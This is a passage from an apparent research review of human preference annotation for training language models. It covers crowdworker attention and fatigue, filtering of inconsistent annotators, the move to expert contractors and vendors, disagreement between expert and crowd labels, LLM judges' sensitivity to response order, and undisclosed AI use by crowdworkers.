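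This literature has commercial ties. Leib Litman, one of Rivera's co-authors, co-founded CloudResearch, which owns Connect, one of the two platforms that did well in Kay's comparison. The other, Prolific, carries a summary of Kay's paper on its website. The gap between platforms in Kay's comparison is too wide to dismiss because of these ties, but the comparison between Prolific and Connect rests on only 100 people from each.

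All these studies used surveys, so they don't show how carefully people on each platform compare chatbot answers. A platform's reputation can also change. Kennedy and colleagues note that earlier MTurk samples had generally produced better data than student samples and even some high-quality national samples.

### Changes within a single session

Attention can also change within one sitting. For CIFAR-10H, a dataset of image labels, 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 pictures into ten categories and completed ten attention checks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 pictures with the last 100. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 workers' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. Nine of these 18 had passed the dataset's attention-check threshold of 75%.

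Workers' accuracy declined in different ways. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy around pictures 100 to 120, recovered, and still passed nine of the ten checks. Checks appeared once every 20 pictures on average, so a lapse that short may coincide with only one check.

These 18 workers are 0.7% of the 2,571, and a few may be included by chance. Even if every worker had a constant accuracy of 94.9%, one or two would probably show a fall this large, and more would if some workers were less accurate throughout. Harder pictures don't explain the falls, since other workers stayed accurate on the same ones. Severe decline within a session was therefore real but rare in this task. It could be more common in preference labelling, where an annotator may have to read two long responses before every choice.

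Experts tire as well. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases (their specificity) in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. In another study, of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, the trainees' drafts matched the final, reviewed versions less closely as the day went on, with a partial recovery around lunch. A project that replaces crowdworkers with doctors should still expect some variation over the working day.

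An annotator's decline is harder to see in preference labeling than in labeling pictures or reading mammograms, because preference labels usually have no right answer to measure accuracy against. A project can still record each label's position in the session and look for patterns, such as whether annotators choose the longer response more often in their second hour.

### Stress as a possible cause

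Fatigue makes annotators less accurate, but the psychological strain that concerns Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would consistently bias them towards responses that validate the user and delay practical advice. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the preference task or from other work for the same vendor, such as labelling violent content.

In their model, a fraction f of the labels come from annotators in this state, which raises their probability of choosing the validating response by δ. The pool's overall preference for that response then rises by fδ. If f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, the shift is three percentage points.

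Shared working conditions would make the shift harder to measure, because similar annotators give partly redundant information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula from survey statistics, the design effect:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of annotators in each cluster, such as one vendor's office, and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, D is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These inputs are illustrative, since no one has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

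Strain among annotators has been documented mainly in content moderation and safety labelling. For preference labelling, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit framework with five predictions but do not demonstrate an effect. The most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for validating responses will grow with their cumulative exposure to distressing content, but only labs and vendors have the records to test it. Outsiders could test some of the other predictions by comparing finished models, for example by checking whether one is unusually validating only when users are in distress. But a company may have designed its model that way, so a positive result would not show that stressed annotators were the cause.

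### Whether a label records a preference at all

An alert and rested annotator may still have no preference to report. Survey researchers have studied this problem since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly correlated. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF has the same problem. They divide annotators' responses into four types, each illustrated here by one person's repeated scores for the same chatbot answer on a 100-point scale.

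| Type | What produces the response | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but must answer | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
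| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads or misunderstands the task | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency to tell these types apart. Annotators should give similar answers when they see an item again later, when its wording changes but its meaning does not, and when the responses appear in a different order. Their answers to different items about the same value should also be consistent with each other. None of these tests can detect annotators who each consistently apply a different definition, such as one who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean comforting.

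The repeat test used the chatbot ratings in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where the same person had rated two very similar items, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. This overstates how often people contradicted themselves, because the chatbot's response was identical in only 65 of the 136 cases. In the other 71, the responses differed, so the person may have had good reason to score them differently.

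For a stricter analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 cases with the same prompt, response and model. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They judged for themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they classed every inconsistent score for a greeting or similar pleasantry as a non-attitude. Inattention could also explain many of these scores. They reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, but the evidence from MTurk and CIFAR-10H suggests that passing such checks is weak proof of attention.

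The wording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and people's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor pair may not be, since its two versions had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7. Excluding that pair lowers the 16.7% figure to about 13%. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, but in 7.9% of cases people rated the less harmful one more than 15 points higher.

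### What happens when a project removes inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects a pool's overall verdict. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. A low ratio means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means the ratings vary as much within a theme as in a random set.

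The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the average by less than this, about 6.6 points if both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, but the paper's abstract describes the full gap as the shift caused by filtering.

A simulation had groups of five annotators vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with groups drawn from the full pool, groups from the more consistent half gave a different majority label for 17 prompts, and groups from the less consistent half did so for 11. Filtering out inconsistent annotators reportedly flipped the label for 18.6% of prompts, but that figure may combine the two counts, which would fit a set of about 150 prompts. If so, filtering itself changed about 11% of the labels, which is still a lot for what many projects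 would regard as routine cleaning.

A filter can remove people whose views are unusual but sincere. In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue generally against treating disagreement as error. They distinguish mistakes, such as misreading the instructions, from legitimate differences in what people value. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due to pure error.

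Ghafouri and colleagues test whether annotators are consistent with themselves, not whether they agree with the majority, so someone who steadily holds an unpopular view should pass. This partly answers the minority-view objection, though they do not address it by name. They also found that traits such as race, age, education and politics explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so the filter would probably not single out a demographic group.

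This does not fully protect minority views. The annotators the filter removed were more lenient about harm, and leniency may be a considered position. The ratio may also penalise careful distinctions. An annotator who rates every prompt about drugs at 90 looks perfectly consistent on that theme, while one who gives 10 to a question about treating an overdose and 95 to a request for a synthesis recipe looks inconsistent. People may also hold minority views less firmly, and so rate less consistently. If 20% of a pool holds a minority view, and a filter removes three quarters of that group but only half of everyone else, the group's share of the pool falls to 11%.

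Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can discard valid information, and suggest the milder option of giving inconsistent annotators less weight. They leave open whether either approach produces a better reward model. A project using either approach should apply the same rule to every wave. If a lab introduced this filter in July, its average harm rating could rise by six or seven points even if nothing about its annotators had changed.

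Before excluding anyone, a project could ask the flagged annotators to relabel some comparisons on which they disagreed with the majority. If most of them make the same choices again, the filter is probably removing a minority point of view.

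## The move from crowdworkers to screened contractors and paid experts

Besides filtering out some annotators, AI developers have replaced whole pools, moving from anonymous crowdworkers to contractors they had tested, and then to people with degrees or work experience in the subject. The papers behind the well-known preference datasets show this change fairly clearly. There is less evidence on how it affects the labels, because crowdworkers and experts have seldom judged the same responses.

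### Who labelled the well-known datasets

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI used freelancers from Scale AI, a data-labelling company that also handled the quality checks. Annotators picked the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. A researcher and an annotator agreed 38% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts, and 44% on passages meant to sound positive.

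OpenAI supervised its annotators much more closely for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The researchers built their own labelling website, kept only people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, held office hours, and fired the weakest performers. On one set of two-way comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Leaving out the annotators with lower agreement rates, however, did not make the reward model more accurate. The researchers also watched for "labeler drift" and found that preferences stayed roughly constant.

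*WebGPT* (2021), which studied question answering with a web browser, began with ten contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and then added 46 from the labelling company Surge AI, who supplied about 75% of the data. Most of the contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. Five people produced about half of the data, so a small core did much of the work, as on MTurk.

Ouyang and colleagues describe a four-part screening test for InstructGPT contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and named the cultural groups whose sensitivities they felt able to recognise. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without testing them. Members of the untested group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the tested group, so the test did not increase agreement. It may still have selected people who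 handled sensitive prompts better.

Anthropic relied mostly on MTurk for its 2022 dataset, and admitted only US workers with the platform's "master" qualification. Bai and colleagues reviewed how well workers wrote and how interesting their conversations were, expecting good writers to be good judges. At the time, about 20 workers accounted for roughly 80% of the data. Workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn that the pool changed during the project and that its quality probably improved, which complicates comparisons between models trained on early and late data.

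*Llama 2* (2023) reports 14 weekly batches of comparisons, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last because Meta kept adding annotators and the experienced ones worked faster. The first seven batches supplied only 20% of the 1.4 million labels, so the dataset mostly reflects the later pool. Annotators also increasingly rated pairs as nearly equal. Meta attributes this to its improving models, whose answers became harder to tell apart, but new annotators who hesitated to state strong preferences would have produced the same trend.

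*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3's reward models on all its preference data but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization. The reward model therefore learned from a mix of annotator pools, while direct preference optimization relied on the newest one. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, gives the total amount of preference data Meta collected for Llama 2, but for Llama 3 it gives only a general statement that quantity and quality improved.

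Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets show the move to specialists most clearly. *HelpSteer* (2023) used about 200 US annotators from Scale AI. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) used about 1,000 and removed prompts containing code because its annotators lacked the expertise to judge it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) brought code back and hired annotators with software engineering experience for it. It also required relevant degrees for science prompts and fluency in the language for non-English prompts.

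Hiring for skill also changed where the annotators lived. In HelpSteer3, Americans made up 57% of annotators for general prompts but 25% for code prompts, where 20% were Indian and 15% Egyptian. A difference between the labels on these two kinds of prompt could come from the subject, the annotators' training or their nationality.

MultiPref, released in 2024, deliberately used two pools of annotators. Every comparison received two labels from ordinary crowdworkers and two from annotators classed as experts. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that all 189 annotators came from Prolific and that education was one factor in determining expertise.

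| Dataset | Year | Source of annotators | Screening and checks | Record of annotators | Overlapping labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 2020 | Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge | Paid training; minimum speed and agreement | A profile for each person | 10–20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool |
| WebGPT | 2021 | Upwork and Surge AI | Paid trial with manual checks | OpenAI knew each person's share | About 100 tasks that everyone completed |
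| InstructGPT | 2022 | About 40 people from Upwork and Scale AI | Four-part test | OpenAI could group labels by person | Some; amount not given |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 2022 | MTurk and Upwork | Spot checks of writing | Anthropic tracked prolific workers | Researchers rejudged about 320 examples |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Outside vendors | Manual review, perhaps only of example answers | Data not released | Some; amount not given |
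| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | About 1,000 people from Scale AI | At least two human reviews; removal of distrusted annotators | Individual labels released later | 3–5 per response |
| MultiPref | 2024 | 189 people from Prolific | Qualification partly by education | Individual labels, marked crowd or expert | 4 per pair |
| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | Over 6,400 people from Scale AI and Translated | Degree, experience or fluency for specialist tasks | Individual labels available | 3–5 per pair |

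Annotator identities are more useful than individual labels for studying drift. A dataset can list three votes on every pair without showing whether the same person voted in March and in September. Researchers may also merge pools that a dataset keeps separate. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) combines MultiPref's crowd and expert votes into one proportion for each pair. This is reasonable for modelling disagreement, but it hides any difference between the two groups.

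High agreement in a finished dataset is weak evidence that its annotators judged responses similarly. In HelpSteer2, the weighted Cohen's kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.706 after Nvidia clarified its guidelines, kept only the three labels closest to one another and had the vendor remove unreliable annotators, and to 0.791 after Nvidia dropped responses with large remaining disagreements. Together, these steps removed about half of all annotations. When Zhang and colleagues restored the high-disagreement samples and derived preferences from the ratings, they obtained a kappa of 0.389.

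Managed annotators can also learn to agree with their employer. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, used 70 full-time workers supervised by the company AIJet. Their agreement rate in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months, partly because the researchers replaced an overly simple definition of harm. A lab that combined the first and last batches would be mixing labels made to two different standards, even though the same company supplied both.

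### The labour market in 2025 and 2026

The demand for expertise also changed which companies supply annotators. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Days later, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI was cutting ties with Scale AI.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI began withdrawing from Scale before the deal, because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. But OpenAI's finance chief had signalled only a week earlier that the company would keep working with Scale, so the deal may have hastened the break. OpenAI had an obvious reason not to depend on a supplier half owned by a competitor, and Reuters reported that Google planned to leave too. Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

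Scale began with large numbers of contractors who labelled text and images, and later recruited better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. Even so, OpenAI turned increasingly to newer firms such as Mercor, which had used AI to recruit technology workers and now finds experts for AI developers.

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, made a similar change inside its own workforce in September 2025, when it cut about 500 generalist annotators in favour of specialists. By the time Amazon scheduled MTurk's closure a year later, some of the largest buyers of human data had already turned away from generalists.

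Lambert notes that much of today's demand for human data is for prompts and difficult tasks, which experts write without comparing responses. The growth of expert firms therefore doesn't necessarily bring a matching growth in expert preference labels. The companies have not published figures showing how many of their preference labels now come from specialists.

### Why a new vendor means a new pool

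Ordinary turnover leaves most of a pool in place from one quarter to the next, but a change of vendor can replace everyone on the same day, because the vendor recruits the annotators, holds their contracts and assigns their work. When the whole pool changes, the average label can shift by the full gap between the old annotators and the new ones. The customer may never meet the annotators. BeaverTails' researchers, for example, had no direct contact with theirs.

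The customer can give the new vendor the same written instructions, but the old pool also picked up some of its habits from training examples, answers to annotators' questions and the work that reviewers rejected. Nvidia and Scale AI spent much of the HelpSteer2 project settling edge cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. A new vendor's staff may settle these cases differently.

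Direct evidence of vendor effects is limited. *Llama 2* reports that different platforms and vendors led to "markedly different" model performance, but this refers to answers that people wrote for the model to imitate, not preference labels.

In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's annotators often called one response clearly better, while those from Translated, a language-services company, gave more hedged judgments. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its annotators to be decisive. They also note that Translated's annotators judged non-English prompts, which came from an older and possibly easier collection. HelpSteer2 supports the second explanation, because most of its prompts came from that older collection and its labels are similarly hedged, even though Scale AI supplied the annotators. To separate the two explanations, Nvidia would have needed both vendors to label some of the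 same pairs.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used the overlap between annotator pools in MultiPref to measure how much the choice of annotators matters. The dataset contains 10,461 comparisons between the outputs of six models. The MultiPref paper assumed that annotators within each group did not vary, and left the question for later work. Few other datasets would have allowed this measurement. In PRISM, for instance, only one participant rated each conversation.

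Each pool supplied only two labels per comparison, so it had a clear verdict only when the two matched. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so on half the comparisons the "expert majority" depended on a rule for resolving disagreements. Jha avoided such rules by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons (27.6%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one pool chose a winner and the other called a tie.

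The 9.2% amounts to about 265 comparisons. Jha considers it a minimum, because comparisons on which both pools are unanimous are probably easier than the rest. Across the whole dataset, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the tie-breaking rule. The lowest value comes from treating a split pool as undecided, which leaves the same 265 reversals but divides them by all 10,461 comparisons.

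It is harder to say how much of the disagreement comes from expertise. Suppose there were only one pool, and 80% of its members preferred the same response on every comparison. Two people drawn at random would both choose the popular response 64% of the time and both choose the other 4% of the time. If a second pair judged the same comparison and both pairs were unanimous, the chance that they named opposite winners would be

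2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04)² = 0.11

A reversal rate of 9.2% could arise between two samples of annotators from the same pool. MultiPref has too few labels per comparison to rule this out, because checking would require comparing two unanimous pairs of annotators from that pool.

Jha's second dataset comes from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Its authors and recruited experts judged some of the same answers. In 246 cases where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Neither group consisted of ordinary crowdworkers, yet they picked opposite winners about as often as MultiPref's two pools did. The item-level figures are good evidence that the choices of a couple of annotators poorly predict those of another couple, but weaker evidence that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences.

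### Why the ranking of six models did not move

Jha also ranked MultiPref's six models by the share of comparisons they won, first with expert labels and then with crowd labels. Both sets of labels produced the same order, as they did for the six models in MT-Bench. Four of five tie-breaking rules left the MultiPref ranking unchanged, and the fifth moved four models. Jha attributes that exception to the second response winning more often than the first in the dataset.

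Reversals have little effect on a ranking if they cancel out. A model that loses 100 comparisons when the pool changes may win 110 others, and only the net gain of ten affects its win rate. Across the six models, win rates under crowd labels differed from those under expert labels by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

Two neighbouring models swap places only if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. Jha puts the standard deviation of this difference at 2.6 points. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, then

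P(swap) = P(Z > g / 2.6)

where g is the gap in percentage points and Z is a standard normal variable. The gaps between neighbours in MultiPref were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The formula gives the closest pair a 38% chance of swapping, so an unchanged ranking involved some luck.

Adding models within the same range narrows the gaps between them and creates more pairs that can swap. The best and worst models were about 20 points apart. With six evenly spaced models, the gaps would be 4.0 points and the chance of at least one swap would be 0.28. With ten, the gaps would be 2.2 points, each of the nine neighbouring pairs would have about a 20% chance of swapping, and the chance of at least one swap would be 0.86. With 20, it would be 0.9997.

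To support this extrapolation, Jha resampled the MultiPref comparisons and ranked the models again. At least one model changed rank in 28.2% of trials, very close to the 28.1% the formula gives for six models. But that figure assumes the models are evenly spaced. With the actual gaps, the formula gives about 61%, and the closest pair alone accounts for 38%, so the match looks like a coincidence. The formula also treats shifts as independent across models, although one model's win is another's loss, and Jha had only six models to test it on.

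The broader argument doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. Models that are nearly tied can easily change places when the pool changes, and large public leaderboards contain many near-ties. But "at least one displacement" can mean only a small change. In a 20-model ranking, one swap between neighbours leaves 189 of the 190 pairs in the same order. Such swaps matter more to a developer choosing between the top two models than to one who wants to know whether a model is near the top or the bottom.

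### LLM judges and the crowd

An LLM judge is a language model that compares responses in place of a person. Developers often validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with human labels, and Jha tested whether that rate depends on who supplies the labels. Three judges each compared 2,500 MultiPref pairs in both orders. The agreement figures below cover only the pairs on which a judge chose the same response both times.

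| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Verdicts reversed by swapping order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. When Jha included the inconsistent pairs, the differences shrank to 2.2 to 4.3 points, and the confidence intervals for two of the judges touched zero. An earlier run of the second judge, with half as many pairs, was also inconclusive. The differences consistently favour the crowd, but they are small and somewhat fragile.

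The cause of the lean is unknown. Jha first attributed it to noise in the labels, which would have made it strongest in the most consistent judge. The lean was instead weakest in that judge, so he withdrew the explanation. He now suggests that these models may have learned crowd preferences from their training data, but he had no records of that data to check.

Other choices affected the judges more than the pool did. Swapping the order of the responses reversed at least 23.7% of each judge's verdicts. In a separate test of 500 pairs, Jha changed only the required output format, and one judge gave the same answer just 47.2% of the time. A developer who reports a judge's agreement with people therefore needs to state the output format, the order of the responses, and who the people were.

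### What an expert is, and where expertise helps

The word "expert" covers quite different people in these studies. MultiPref's experts were Prolific workers who qualified partly through their education, so Jha's comparison of two groups on one platform does not show how practising doctors or lawyers would differ from crowdworkers. In HelpSteer3, specialists needed a relevant degree, software engineering experience or fluency in a language, depending on the task. InstructGPT's contractors qualified through a test of their judgment and did not need a degree.

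Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts thoroughly, and found that the workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Anyone could have caught those errors by clicking the links. Expertise is most clearly valuable for problems that are harder to catch, such as a subtle bug in a program or a dangerous drug interaction.

But errors cause only a minority of disagreements between annotators. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disputed comparisons from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and assigned one or more causes to each. Errors played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while response length played a part in 38% and 44%. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. A jeweller could check any claims about the metals,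 but is no better placed than other annotators to judge how much the user wants to read.

Experts may be worse than non-experts at judging whether an answer suits the reader's level. One user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. One response brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other described the theory's seemingly absurd consequences in simpler terms. A physicist might prefer the first response for its precision, even though the user might understand only the second.

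Better instructions can achieve some of what developers hope to get from experts. Nvidia told its annotators to focus on substance, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) concludes from their written reasons that this guidance worked. But instructions cannot give someone the knowledge to find a hidden bug, so they replace expertise better on general prompts than on code.

The case for using experts on factual questions and a broader pool on matters of taste is plausible, but Jha did not test it, because he did not separate the two kinds of comparison. MultiPref's labels would allow a first test. If the argument is right, experts should agree with one another more often than crowdworkers do on factual comparisons, but not on poems or gift advice.

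## Annotators who use AI without saying so

Projects hire annotators, whether crowdworkers or doctors, for their own judgment. An annotator who asks a chatbot for the answer supplies the chatbot's judgment instead, and the stored label looks the same either way. Some projects allow annotators to consult AI models, as the guidelines for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) do.

The labels for InstructGPT and for Anthropic's 2022 dataset predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In any round of labeling since then, annotators could have used AI without disclosing it, even if they were the same people who labeled the earlier data. But nearly all the evidence about how common this is comes from people writing summaries or survey answers, and very little comes from people choosing between two responses.

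### Text, choices and automated respondents

Discussions of the problem often merge three practices that affect a preference dataset in different ways.

Annotators may paste in AI-written text. Preference projects ask for a lot of writing, since annotators often compose the prompts and sometimes explain their choices. An annotator can pick a response unaided and then have a chatbot write the explanation, without affecting the label.

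Annotators may also ask an AI which response to choose. The AI's choice then replaces the annotator's label and leaves no text to examine for signs of AI use. This changes the dataset only where the annotator would have chosen differently.

An automated respondent is software that opens the task, reads the questions and submits all the answers without human input. One operator could run it on many tasks at once, so a pool might contain far fewer people than accounts.

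Researchers classify AI use in different ways. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) call any selective use of AI "partial mediation", whether people paste its text or copy its choices, and a fully automated session "full delegation". They see the two as ends of a continuum. They also warn that people who use no AI may behave differently because they expect others to be using it.

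### Estimates from summaries and survey answers

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives the earliest estimate of undisclosed AI use, for a task that suits chatbots well. The researchers paid MTurk workers a dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an older study and on summaries from ChatGPT, and in tests it told the two apart at least 97% of the time. They then applied it to 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It classed 21 (46%) as AI-written with a probability cutoff of 50%, and 15 (33%) with a cutoff of 98%.

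With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 20% to 45% for the lower figure and from 31% to 61% for the higher one. Keystroke records gave the classifier some support, since it classed as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), a larger team that included two Prolific employees, repeated the task on Prolific. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they estimated that about a third of the summaries were AI-written. Three weeks later, they divided 720 people among nine versions of the task to test countermeasures. With no restrictions, the estimated AI-written share was 27.6%. It fell to about 16% when the instructions told people not to use ChatGPT and the page either showed the abstract as an image or blocked copying and pasting.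 A gentler request to summarise the abstract "in your own words" had no clear effect.

*AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports on a survey by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero in which nearly a third of about 800 Prolific participants said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. Fewer than 10% said they did so very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. People who were newer to Prolific were more likely to report using AI, as were men, Black participants, Republicans and people with college degrees. If newcomers do use AI more, turnover could raise AI use in a pool even if no individual changes their habits.

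The highest figure for Prolific, 45%, is the share of participants in a pilot by Rilla and colleagues who copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some of these participants' answers were plainly machine-written, but people also copy text for other reasons, and Rilla and colleagues present the pilot as an illustration, not an estimate of prevalence. In the main study, they blocked copying and pasting and added checks for bots, and 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

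*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* covers three studies with a total of 928 Prolific participants. The researchers compared each flagged participant's keystrokes with the submitted answer to see whether the participant could have typed it. About 9% of participants submitted answers that they probably had not typed, despite measures to deter this. Keystrokes can't show who or what wrote the text, so the 9% includes any other outsourcing, such as getting a friend to answer.

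Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk. They admitted only US participants with approval rates above 98%, and flagged those who said they had used a chatbot or whose copying and pasting suggested they had. They flagged four of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on MTurk.

The MTurk result may not represent 41 different people, because about 41% of the participants had closely related internet addresses. Some may also have reported using AI only because they were clicking at random, which isn't evidence that they used a chatbot. Xu and Malkin consider such answers a useful warning either way.

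| Source | Date and platform | Sample and task | Evidence of AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023, MTurk | 44 people summarising medical abstracts | Classifier, checked against keystrokes | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 3 July 2023, Prolific | 168 people, same task | Classifier | 33–35% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 23 July 2023, Prolific | 720 people in nine groups, same task | Classifier | 27.6% unrestricted, about 16% with the strictest measures |
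| Zhang, Xu and Alvero, in Zulkey | Reported 2024, Prolific | About 800 people asked about their habits | Self-report of any past use | Nearly a third |
| Rilla and colleagues | Reported 2025, Prolific | Pilot with an open-ended question | Any copying or pasting | 45%, not a prevalence estimate |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | May–July 2025, Prolific | 928 people in three studies | Keystrokes | About 9%, with deterrents |
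| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025, Prolific | 50 people, short survey | Pasting and self-report | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025, MTurk | 49 people, same survey | Pasting and self-report | 83.7% |

### Why the figures do not form a trend

These data don't support the conclusions that AI use on Prolific fell from a third to less than a tenth in two years and that use on MTurk doubled over the same period, although a graph of the numbers would show both trends.

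The tasks and questions differed between studies. Veselovsky and colleagues chose medical abstracts because summarising them is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. People have less to gain from asking an AI to write a few sentences about drones. In any group where people use AI only sometimes, asking whether they have ever done so will also produce a higher figure than asking whether they just did. The 9% in the keystroke studies is what remained after the researchers had tried to discourage AI use, so the fairest comparison from 2023 is with the restricted groups, at about 16%, rather than with the third who used AI freely.

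The detection method matters at least as much. In the unrestricted group of July 2023, the classifier estimated AI use at 27.6%. Only 15.8% of the same people admitted to it, and only 10.9% showed one of two strict signs: an implausibly fast completion or traces of the ChatGPT website in the pasted text. A researcher who relied on self-reports one year and a classifier the next could therefore report a rise of about 12 percentage points even if the pool's habits had not changed.

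Self-reports miss many AI users. Of the 31 people in the 2023 experiment who showed one of the strict signs, only 11 admitted using AI. Xu and Malkin flagged five of their 150 Prolific participants across three versions of the survey, but none of the 150 admitted using AI.

Chance could also have shifted these estimates considerably. Four people out of 50 is 8%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Veselovsky and colleagues' estimate fell from 35.2% to 27.6% in 20 days even though they kept the platform, task and type of classifier the same, and chance could explain that difference.

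Measuring a trend would require repeating the same task on the same platform for several years and judging the answers by the same standard. It is hard to keep that standard constant with a classifier, because one trained on ChatGPT text from 2023 may not recognise text from later models.

The evidence for differences between platforms is stronger. Xu and Malkin used the same survey, entry requirements and criteria on both platforms within two months, and the gap between 8% and 83.7% is too wide for small samples to explain. It also fits the other evidence of MTurk's decline. A project that moved from MTurk to Prolific in 2025 would probably have reduced undisclosed AI use in its written data, but the move would also have changed its annotator pool in other ways.

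Measures to prevent AI use can alter the data in other ways. In the 2023 experiment, people told not to use ChatGPT kept fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for a second group on MTurk, they suspected AI use in at least 27.5% of participants, compared with 83.7% in the unrestricted group. But 29.4% of the second group gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. A ban introduced halfway through a project could therefore replace fluent AI-generated text with poor answers written by people.

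### The dispute over automated respondents

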